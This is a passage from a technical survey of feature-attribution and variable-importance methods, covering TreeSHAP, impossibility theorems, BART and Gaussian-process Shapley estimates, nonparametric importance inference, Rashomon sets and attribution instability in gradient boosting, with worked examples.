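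### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP has two versions. If the analyst supplies a background sample, the usual software uses it to compute the interventional version. Otherwise, it computes the path-dependent version, which follows the branch that the case takes at a split on a known input. At a split on an unknown input, this version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

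With independent inputs, this rule gives the same expectations as the other value functions. With dependent inputs it can match none of them. Suppose two inputs that are each 0 or 1 agree in 80% of cases, f is 1 if both are 1, and the tree splits on x1 first. For the case where both inputs are 1, the expectations are:

| | Observational | Interventional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
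| x1 known | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| x2 known | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of x1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| SHAP value of x2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The function and the case are symmetric in the two inputs, but path-dependent TreeSHAP gives x1 three times as much credit as x2. A tree that splits on x2 first makes the same predictions but reverses the credit. Impurity importance has the same weakness, and averaging over many trees reduces it in both cases. This dependence on tree structure may help explain why TreeSHAP's estimates in Bénard's experiment were closer to the functional ANOVA than to either theoretical target.

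Both versions are fast because each leaf has a simple value function. A leaf contributes its stored number multiplied by one factor for each input on its path. In the path-dependent version, the factor for a known input is 1 if the case satisfies the path's conditions on that input and 0 otherwise. The factor for an unknown input is the share of rows that stay on the path. TreeSHAP needs only one running total per set size, updated as it moves down the tree, to add up the contributions over all sets. This takes about D² steps for a leaf at depth D. An ensemble of 200 trees with 64 leaves at depth 6 needs roughly 460,000 steps per prediction, whereas going through every subset of 20 inputs would take about a million evaluations of the whole ensemble.

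Rundel and colleagues describe a newer route, which several groups published in 2026. Choose a probability τ uniformly between 0 and 1 and include each other input in S with that probability. Averaged over τ, this gives every set exactly its Shapley weight, so the Shapley value becomes an integral over τ. For the earlier tree that predicts 1 when two independent uniform inputs both exceed 0.5, take a case that satisfies both conditions. The average prediction is 1/4, and learning either input doubles the expectation, so

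φ1 = ∫ ¼ (1 + τ) dτ = 3/8.

The two inputs get 3/8 each, which together make up the difference between the average of 1/4 and the prediction of 1. Because the integrand is always a polynomial in τ, a weighted sum of its values at about p/2 points gives the exact answer.

### What a SHAP value does not reveal about nearby changes

A positive SHAP value does not necessarily mean that raising the input would raise the prediction, and a value near zero does not necessarily mean that the input doesn't matter for this case. Both misreadings are common, and they can occur even when the inputs are independent and the values are computed exactly.

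Amoukou and Brunel show that SHAP can credit an input even when changing it would not change the prediction. Their examples are functions that use different inputs in different regions. In a simplified version, f equals X1 if X3 is negative and X2 otherwise, all three inputs have mean zero, and X3 is negative half the time. At x1 = 2, x2 = 4 and x3 = −1, the prediction is 2, and the SHAP values are 1.5 for x1, 1 for x2 and −0.5 for x3. Changing x2 alone would not affect this prediction, because the function does not use x2 when x3 is negative. x2 gets its credit from the sets of known inputs that exclude x3, where knowing that x2 = 4 raises the expected prediction. Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a violation of a basic requirement. They propose grouping cases in which the same inputs matter and measuring, within each group, how much accuracy falls without each input.

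Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result. It has four premises:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].
- It is linear. If f is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to continue the same local behaviour in many ways further out. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.
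- Some of the background distribution lies outside the neighbourhood of x that the user cares about.

The user sees only the attributions and must decide between two descriptions of the model near x, for instance that the prediction rises with xj or that it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues score a decision rule by two probabilities, which are its worst-case chances of being right under each description. Flipping a coin instead of using the attributions gives two probabilities that add up to 1. Under the four premises, no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed a higher total.

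For example, if f has a single input x, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, then by completeness the SHAP value of x at x = 0.8 is f(0.8) minus the average of f.

| Model | Near x = 0.8 | f(0.8) | Average of f | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x everywhere | rises | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.6 − x from 0.7 to 0.9, and 0.425 elsewhere | falls | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 0.425 elsewhere | flat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

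The SHAP value depends on the function's height at x and on its average, and neither determines the slope. Tree ensembles have the same problem, since their small steps could replace the slopes. A SHAP value of zero doesn't determine the slope either. For the model f(x) = x, where x averages 0.5, the SHAP value is zero at x = 0.5, but the slope there is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival.

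The theorem does not rule out using SHAP values to account for the gap between a prediction and the average, which is what they are defined to do. It also fails for restricted classes such as linear models, where the attributions do reveal the slope. Strictly, it doesn't cover observational SHAP values with correlated inputs either, because they are not linear in the required sense. For f = X1, the other input gets 0.8 in the earlier table when it should get zero. This exception does not make observational SHAP values a reliable guide to what the model does near x.

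Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the methods also fail with significant probability for random polynomial models, and they report failures on eight standard tabular and image data sets. These results address a more serious objection, that the guarantee concerns the worst possible model and fitted models may be better behaved. They recommend deciding exactly what question needs an answer, then evaluating the model at many nearby points. For a fitted forest or boosted ensemble this takes milliseconds, so there is little reason to infer the effect of a change from a SHAP value.

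*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem for offering no clear way forward. The paper proves a different impossibility result, in which attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing to groups of inputs instead. In the thermometer example, the two thermometers would get one joint score. This helps with shared information, but a group score for a whole prediction still doesn't give a slope.

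*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) finds that standard attributions for loan decisions can highlight inputs that an applicant cannot usefully change. In one of its examples, 22.2% of rejected applicants could do nothing to reverse the decision, so any list of important inputs would mislead them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are nearly redundant, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models order the inputs differently.

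### Shapley effects from BART

For a BART ensemble with independent inputs, a double sum over leaves gives the exact explained variance v(S) of any set of inputs S. With 50 inputs and 1,000 posterior draws, however, exact Shapley effects would need about 10¹⁸ of these variances. Horiguchi and Pratola instead draw one random set S for each input j and posterior draw, and compute v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), which needs only 100,000 variances. Each difference is a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over the posterior draws.

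They describe two ways of drawing S as equivalent, but only taking the inputs that precede j in a random order gives the correct Shapley weights. The other way includes each input other than j with probability 0.5. This splits pairwise interactions correctly, but it gives each member of a three-way interaction a quarter of the variance instead of a third, so a quarter of the interaction is missing from the total. Drawing the probability uniformly between 0 and 1 first, as in the integral above, would fix this.

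Horiguchi and Pratola also prove that the estimates are consistent. If the fitted and true functions both stay between −C and C and their root mean squared difference is δ, each Shapley effect, measured as a variance, is off by at most 8Cδ. BART's posterior concentrates around the true function as data accumulate, so its Shapley effects concentrate around their true values, even when inputs are dependent. The assumptions, listed in the supplement, allow the true function to jump but require it to depend on relatively few inputs. The bound on BART's estimation error has two terms, and the number of candidate inputs, p, appears only in √(d log p / n), where d is the number of active inputs and n the number of observations. Going from 50 candidates to 500 raises this term by 26%. However, the theorem assumes a prior that favours using few inputs, and the models fitted in the main experiments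 did not use one.

Those experiments used 50 rows per input and noise with a quarter of the function's variance. With five active inputs among 5, 50 or 200, the 95% intervals contained the true Shapley effects for two of the four test functions. Coverage was worse for a product of five factors when there were only five inputs, and worst for an alternating sum of products. For that function, adding data helped, but adding trees or allowing deeper ones did not.

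The largest test had 500 inputs, 250 of them active with a Shapley effect of 0.4% each. Trained on 25,000 rows, BART clearly separated the active inputs from the rest, with intervals centred near 0.4% for the active inputs and near zero for the others. The test function has no interactions beyond pairs, so the weighting error doesn't affect this result. The function is also easy in one respect because all active inputs are equally important.

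When inputs are dependent, the exact formula requires the probability of every box under their joint distribution. Horiguchi and Pratola have not implemented this calculation, so they used Monte Carlo sampling in a small test with f = X1 + X2 + X3, where the inputs have variances 1, 1 and 4 and only X2 and X3 are correlated. BART recovered the Shapley effects well from 1,000 rows at correlations from −0.9 to 0.9. At −0.9, the true Shapley effect of X2 is 17% of the variance, while its covariance share is −33%.

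### Gaussian processes: attributions with a mean and a variance

The SHAP values of a Gaussian process's predictions have a distribution, as its Sobol indices do. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic worked out this distribution in 2023 with GP-SHAP, which, according to Mohammadi and colleagues, uses the observational value function. Averaging a Gaussian process over some of its inputs gives a normally distributed quantity, and Shapley values are weighted sums of such quantities, so they are jointly normal. The method still has to estimate the conditional expectations, and it uses an approximation to avoid going through every set of inputs.

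For Gaussian processes with an orthogonal additive kernel, Mohammadi and colleagues avoid both approximations. The SHAP value of input i is the sum of all components that contain i, each divided by its number of inputs. For a case x and one row of training data, let zj be the value of the constrained kernel for input j. Let Ed be the sum of all products of d of these values, leaving out input i, and let w1, w2 and so on be the kernel's weights for each order of interaction. Then the row's coefficient for input i is

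ℓi = zi (w1 + w2E1/2 + w3E2/3 + …).

The mean SHAP value is the sum of these coefficients over all rows, each multiplied by the row's weight α. Newton's identities again give the Ed quickly.

In the earlier example with z values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, suppose all the weights are 1. For the first input, E1 is 0.3 and E2 is 0.02, so its coefficient is 0.5 × (1 + 0.15 + 0.0067) = 0.578. The other two coefficients are 0.263 and 0.138. The three sum to 0.98, which is the kernel value without its constant.

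The number of steps grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of doubling with each added input. In a test with 500 rows and 22 inputs, the algorithm took 0.62 seconds per explanation, while directly calculating just the means took more than 2,600 seconds. With 25 inputs, the direct calculation did not finish in five hours, but the algorithm handled 100 inputs in a few seconds. The variance has a similar formula, but it also includes a product with an n-by-n matrix, which adds computation for tables with many rows.

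The variance is useful when two inputs look equally important. Mohammadi and colleagues explained one prediction from a model of the energy buildings need for heating or cooling. Two inputs had similar mean SHAP values, but one SHAP value was far more uncertain than the other. Because the SHAP values are jointly normal, an analyst can sample them and count how often one input outweighs another. This uncertainty does not include the effect of choosing a different value function, which can be larger.

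The same recursion gives Shapley effects, but only for the posterior mean, so these have no variance.

### ShapleyOG for other black boxes

For a pretrained tabular model or a slow simulator, the only option is to evaluate v(S) for some sets and estimate the Shapley values from those. Most estimators choose the sets by a fixed random scheme. ShapleyOG, by Rundel and colleagues, instead fits a Gaussian process to the values of v(S) observed so far, treating each set as a list of zeros and ones, and next evaluates the sets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

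ShapleyOG evaluates each set of inputs together with its complement, the set of all the other inputs. The Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two worths. If S precedes input i in one order of entry, the complement of S ∪ {i} precedes it in the reverse order. Adding the contributions of i in both orders leaves only differences between sets and their complements. ShapleyOG can therefore model one difference per pair instead of two worths, which makes the slowest matrix calculation up to eight times faster.

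Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 attribution problems with 13 to 111 inputs, including predictions by boosted trees and by the pretrained model TabPFN-3. Averaged over the 14 problems with the full range of budgets, it had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. The best alternative, OddSHAP, needed up to about twice as many evaluations for the same accuracy. On some problems with at most 20 inputs, other estimators did better. ShapleyOG was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, the adaptive method it builds on, with about the same accuracy overall.

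ShapleyOG takes time to choose sets carefully, so it is worth using only if each evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or more. At a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values directly, so such sampling is unnecessary. ShapleyOG also takes the value function as given, so a more accurate estimate doesn't help if the analyst has chosen the wrong function.

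## How attributions vary with the sample, the noise and the training run

Attributions usually change when an analyst repeats them on new data or retrains the same model with another random seed. Some of this variation shrinks with more data and some with more computation, and a standard interval rarely accounts for all of it.

### Five sources of variation

- Noise in Y: measuring the same cases again would give different outputs.
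- The finite sample: another sample would contain different cases.
- Random choices in training: forests resample rows, boosting programs often draw random subsets of rows and inputs, and tuning tries random settings.
- Equally accurate models: many different functions may fit the data about equally well, and the training algorithm returns only one of them.
- Monte Carlo error in the attribution: pick-freeze estimates and shuffled columns depend on random draws.

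The posterior distributions of BART and Gaussian processes cover only part of this list.

| Source | BART posterior | Gaussian process posterior, kernel parameters fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in Y | covers it | covers it |
| Finite sample | covers uncertainty about the function, not about the input distribution | same |
| Random choices in training | omits differences between sampler runs that have not converged | omits differences between random starts in fitting the kernel |
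| Equally accurate models | covers sums of trees that the prior allows | covers functions that the kernel makes plausible |
| Monte Carlo error | none with exact formulas; otherwise it widens the interval | same |

The posterior interval in the second row is computed as if the input distribution were known exactly. But a Sobol index depends on how the inputs vary, as in the measles example, and an analyst who estimates their distribution from 200 rows of data knows it only roughly.

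Which sources of variation matter depends on what the attribution is meant to describe. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) treats the fitted model as a fixed function and sets aside its estimation error, so a bad model is not counted as a fault of the importance measure. This is reasonable for an auditor who has to explain a lender's existing model, and if the input distribution is known, only Monte Carlo error remains. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) defines importance for the population and treats the model as a means of estimating it. A scientist who wants to know what predicts a disease needs this approach, and then all five sources matter.

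### Importance without a model

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques*, define the importance of input j as the R² that the best possible predictor loses when it may not use that input:

ψj = R²(m) − R²(m₋j) = E[(m(X) − m₋j(X))²] / Var(Y).

Here m₋j is the average of Y given all the inputs except Xj. The measure is the drop in R² when Xj is removed, where both R² values come from the best predictors of any form, not just linear ones. It equals the total Sobol index of Xj for m, multiplied by the R² of m. The definition also applies to a group of inputs removed together.

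To estimate ψj, an analyst fits one regressor f to all the inputs and another, g, without input j. The obvious next step is to put f and g into the right-hand formula:

naive estimate = Σ (f(Xi) − g(Xi))² / Σ (Yi − Ȳ)².

This estimate has a bias that shrinks slowly, because the analyst has tuned f and g to predict Y, not to estimate the difference between them. Suppose the true importance is 0.40, g is correct, and f smooths too much, so that it captures only 90% of the effect of Xj at every point. The naive estimate is then 0.9² × 0.40 = 0.324. Williamson and colleagues add a correction based on the errors of f:

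correction = 2 Σ (Yi − f(Xi))(f(Xi) − g(Xi)) / Σ (Yi − Ȳ)².

In the example, f leaves 10% of the effect in its errors, so the correction is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.072. Adding this brings the total to 0.396 and reduces the error from 19% to 1%.

Multiplying out the squares shows that the corrected estimate is exactly R²(f) − R²(g), computed on the same rows. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, explain why this estimate works and extend it to other measures of accuracy. The regression function m has the highest possible R², so a small error in f lowers R² only in proportion to the square of that error. The naive formula does not limit the effect of errors in this way.

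The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 s/√n, where s is the standard deviation over the rows of

[(Yi − g(Xi))² − (Yi − f(Xi))² − ψ̂j(Yi − Ȳ)²] / Var(Y).

This interval accounts for noise and the finite sample. It leaves out the errors in f and g, on the assumption that they become negligible as the sample grows. That requires their root mean squared errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The rate given earlier for ANOVA-BART, n^(−a/(2a + d)), is fast enough when the smoothness a is more than half the highest order of interaction d. In a small sample, changing the random seed can still move the estimate, and the interval does not include that variation.

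Flexible regressors also overfit their training rows. The 2020 paper therefore recommends cross-fitting, which splits the data into several parts, fits f and g on all but one part, and computes both R² values on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the results.

In the 2017 simulations, two inputs had true importances of 0.158 and 0.342, and the samples ranged from 100 to 10,000 rows. The corrected intervals approached the intended 95% coverage as the sample grew. Coverage of the bootstrap intervals around the naive estimate got worse with more data, because the intervals narrowed faster than the bias shrank.

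### Testing for zero importance

The method fails for an input that adds nothing. Then m and m₋j are the same function, so f and g converge to each other and s converges to zero. The interval shrinks along with the estimate, and its width no longer reflects the estimate's error. When Williamson and colleagues simulated an irrelevant input, their 95% intervals almost never contained the true value of zero.

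The 2020 solution estimates R²(m) on one half of the data and R²(m₋j) on the other. The two halves' sampling errors don't cancel, so the standard error of the difference stays meaningful even when the true difference is zero. The test is valid as long as the inputs together have some predictive value.

Splitting the data makes the estimate much less precise. In the example of two thermometers with a correlation of 0.99, the true importance of one thermometer is 0.0033. With 2,000 rows and well-estimated regressions, the large-sample formulas give a standard error of 0.0011 if both R² values are computed from all the rows, and 0.0138 if each is computed from a different half. Splitting therefore reduces the effect from three standard errors to a quarter of one, and making up for the lost precision would take about 170 times as many rows.

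A thermometer that explains 0.3% of the variance may not be worth detecting, but with enough data any nonzero importance becomes statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore also provide a test of whether importance exceeds a threshold that the analyst chooses, such as 1%.

### The minimal axiom

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that every importance measure should satisfy what they call the minimal axiom, which requires that an input get zero importance exactly when Y is independent of it given all the other inputs. They assume that the noise is additive and independent of the inputs, and that no input is an exact function of the others. The inputs with zero importance are then exactly those that m does not depend on.

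| Measure | Meets the axiom |
|---|---|
| Squared coefficient, if m is linear | yes |
| Total Sobol index | yes |
| Permutation importance | yes |
| Shapley division of accuracy, missing inputs drawn independently of the known ones | yes |
| Shapley division of accuracy, missing inputs drawn given the known ones | no |
| R² of the input alone | no |

The two measures that fail are general versions of LMG and the squared correlation. Both also assign influence to an irrelevant input if it is correlated with a relevant one.

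Permutation importance meets the axiom because its limit is zero for the same inputs as the total Sobol index. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that this contradicts a common view that shuffling an input tests only whether that input on its own is related to Y. They know of no fully valid test based on permutation importance for real samples, and an ordinary t-test gives too many false positives, especially when inputs are highly correlated.

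They also show that several methods which textbooks treat as different kinds of explanation estimate the same quantity, the total Sobol index. An analyst can refit the model without the input and record the loss of R², or keep the model, redraw the input from its distribution given the other inputs, and halve the rise in squared error. An analyst who averages the predictions over k redraws before computing the error multiplies the rise by k/(k + 1) instead of one half. Redrawing once has the advantage of correctly identifying irrelevant inputs in large samples if either the model of Y or the model of the input's distribution is right.

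The axiom extends Feldman's exclusion requirement from linear regression to any function and makes it apply in both directions. Grömping's objection to that requirement, that an input with a zero coefficient may still be a cause, applies equally to the axiom. The axiom is also less neutral than its name suggests, because anyone who wants a list of all inputs associated with the output would reject it.

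It also doesn't restrict the size of a nonzero score. Permutation importance and the total Sobol index both meet it, but for one of the thermometers they converge to 2 and 0.02, respectively, before division by the variance of Y.

### A posterior distribution for squared slopes

Deng, Coker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees*, wanted a single measure, with uncertainty, for forests, neural networks, additive models and Gaussian processes. They use the average squared slope:

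ψj(f) = (1/n) Σ (∂f(xi)/∂xj)².

The method has three steps:

1. Write the trained model as a weighted sum of features. For a forest these are the leaves, with softened edges so that the function has slopes.
2. Keep the features and treat the weights as unknown. Bayesian linear regression then gives the weights a normal posterior distribution.
3. Draw many sets of weights and compute ψj for each.

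Deng and colleagues prove that the posterior of ψj concentrates on the true value at least as fast as the model converges to the true function, provided that a small change in the function cannot cause a large change in its slopes. Under further conditions, the posterior intervals also have the right coverage in large samples. The limiting variance is zero for an input that the true function does not depend on, so this approach has the same difficulty at zero importance.

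An input's average squared slope does not measure its share of the variance. In the earlier function 2x1 + 0.2 sin(4πx2), the average squared slopes are 4 for x1 and 3.2 for x2, although x2 accounts for only 6% of the variance. The measure is better suited to identifying which inputs matter at all, which is how Deng and colleagues tested it. In their 320 simulated settings, five inputs affected the output and 20 to 195 others did not. Squared slopes from a forest usually separated the two groups better than impurity importance from the same forest, particularly with few rows and many inputs. Additive models did better on larger data sets with many categorical inputs, and no type of model was best in every setting.

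The posterior omits uncertainty about the features, such as where the trees split, and about tuning settings. Deng and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because their forests beat BART, which accounts for uncertainty about the trees. But they scored BART by how often it used each input, a measure that ranks inputs poorly for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't show whether the omission matters.

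### Many models, one accuracy

Even a perfect account of noise and sampling leaves a practical problem when near-duplicate inputs are available. In the thermometer example, consider every model of the form

f = aX1 + (2 − a)X2 + X3, with a between 0 and 2.

R² is highest at a = 1, where it is 0.833, and falls only to 0.829 at a = 0 or a = 2. Across this range, X1 goes from having no effect to having twice the coefficient of X3, and few test sets are large enough to tell the models apart.

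Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now try to compute the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best one. An analyst can then report the range or the whole distribution of an input's importance over the set, or look for inputs that always outrank others, as *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes.

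*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares importance rankings from the single best small tree with rankings from the best 10,000. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) reached 0.7 on only five data sets, and on one it was 0.02. When the best 100 trees replaced the single tree, the correlation reached 0.7 on 17 data sets. The set of the five most important inputs varied much less than the full ranking, even for single trees.

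*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects 1,000 near-optimal logistic regressions, each using ten of 1,000 inputs, on simulated data with a correlation parameter of 0.9. The main difference between the models is that input 599 often replaces its neighbour, input 600, with similar importance, the same kind of substitution as in the thermometer example.

The range of importances depends on which models count as good. *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which covers several types of model at once, found that one published method's set of good trees included some that predicted worse than a constant. Some of the resulting permutation importances were negative.

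### Concentration in gradient boosting

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose a reason why boosted trees favour one of several near-duplicate inputs. If the first tree happens to split on A instead of its near-duplicate B, the errors passed on to later trees contain less of the signal that A and B share. Both inputs are then less useful to later trees, but Caraker and colleagues argue that A keeps a slight advantage, which accumulates over thousands of trees.

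One test used groups of five inputs with equal effects and correlations of 0.9, and measured importance by the average absolute SHAP value. If the inputs in a group shared importance equally, each would have 20% of the group's total. The largest share rose steadily with the number of trees in a single boosted model, but stayed flat in an average over independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

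The growth is well documented, but the explanation is doubtful. Suppose Y = A + B, where A and B each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Each has a covariance of 1.9 with Y. If the first step fits a straight line in A at a learning rate of 0.1, the covariance of the remaining errors with A drops to 1.71, while the covariance with B drops only to 1.73. The next step therefore uses B, which corrects the imbalance. A tree split on A also removes more of A's signal than of B's, even though trees don't fit straight lines.

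Another possible explanation is that trees added late in training mostly fit noise, which determines how the model divides credit between near-duplicate inputs. The independently trained models would not have this problem because their training stopped early, after about 75 trees on average.

Caraker and colleagues' main comparison used 50 inputs in ten groups of five. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance scores from 50 repetitions with new data. Their method, DASH, trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, drops the inaccurate ones, picks up to 30 that differ in how they use the inputs, and averages their SHAP values.

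| What the analyst explains | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 | Prediction error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |
| Average over 30 random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |

The single large model was the least stable even at a correlation of zero, where there are no near-duplicates to choose between. It also predicted much worse than the others. Both facts suggest that overfitting accounts for part of its instability. The comparison still supports the advice against adding more trees to one model to get stable attributions.

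The differences in the table look small because the groups have very different strengths, which every method ranks roughly correctly. The set of the five most important inputs changed much more between repetitions. Its average overlap was 0.92 for the average over seeds, 0.86 for DASH, 0.55 for the best tuned model and 0.43 for the large model.

A separate experiment used every combination of seven simulated data sets and seven training seeds. For the best tuned model, the training seed accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the data for 38%, with the rest due to their interaction. Under DASH, the variation due to the seed fell by 86% and that due to the data by 31%. Averaging over models therefore mostly removes training randomness and cannot replace a larger sample. The experiment doesn't separate noise in Y from the choice of cases, because each new data set changed both.

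Caraker and colleagues also kept real datasets fixed and changed only the random seeds. For 81 properties of superconductors, stability was 0.84 for the best tuned model and 0.96 for DASH. For measurements of breast tumours, where 21 pairs of inputs have correlations above 0.9, stability was 0.38 for the best tuned model and 0.93 for DASH. For California house prices, where correlations are weaker, the two methods did not differ significantly.

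### Averaging scores or averaging models

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends averaging the models before computing importance, because the averaged model predicts better and so gives less biased scores. The order matters for any measure based on squared error. Suppose Y, X1 and X2 are nearly identical with variance 1, and two models are f = X1 and f = X2. The permutation importance of X1 is 2 in the first model and 0 in the second, an average of 1. In the averaged model, (X1 + X2)/2, it is 0.5.

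This is compatible with DASH, which uses interventional SHAP values. These are linear in the model, so with the same background sample, the average of the SHAP values over several models is exactly the SHAP value of the averaged model. Caraker and colleagues present their results as a challenge to explaining one ensemble, but the ensemble in their comparison was a single boosted model with 2,000 sequential trees. They did not compare DASH with explaining the average of independent models as a whole, which would have given the same attributions.

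### Repeatable or true

Stability alone is weak evidence that a score is informative, because a score that gave every input the same importance on every run would also be perfectly stable. In the same simulation, random forests had a stability of 0.978, as high as any method's, but their prediction error was 0.957 and the overlap of their top five inputs was only 0.38.

Caraker and colleagues also report that DASH agrees better with the true importances, but they acknowledge that this result has limits. They defined the true importance as an equal division within each group, and DASH encourages equal division by giving each tree only 10% to 50% of the inputs. Equal division is correct in their simulation because Y depends on the average of the five inputs in a group. The result doesn't show what DASH would do if only one of the five mattered.

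A simplified example suggests that averaging over models could give stable but wrong attributions. Let Y = X1 + ε, where X1 and the noise have variance 1, and let X2 have a correlation of 0.99 with X1. Suppose half the models see only X1 and learn X1, while the other half see only X2 and learn 0.99X2. The second half's prediction error is only 1% higher, so a filter for accuracy would keep both. The average model is 0.5X1 + 0.495X2. Every repetition would give nearly the same answer, yet the regression function does not contain X2, and the minimal axiom requires its importance to be zero. DASH restricts inputs by tree and not by model, so its split of importance between the two inputs would probably be less extreme.

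Caraker and colleagues cite their own proof that averaging attributions across models gives the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance. The average estimates the expected attribution under the chosen training procedure. A procedure that lets each tree use fewer inputs has a different expected attribution, and adding models only brings the average closer to the expected value for the procedure used. Averaging is a good way to remove the random effects of a single training run, but the equal division of influence among near-duplicate inputs remains an assumption unless there are enough data to test it.

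Scoring near-duplicate inputs as a group avoids the assumption. Williamson and colleagues suggest this after finding their estimates less reliable for highly correlated inputs. With 2,000 rows, the joint importance of the two thermometers is 0.666, and its 95% interval extends only about 0.03 on either side.
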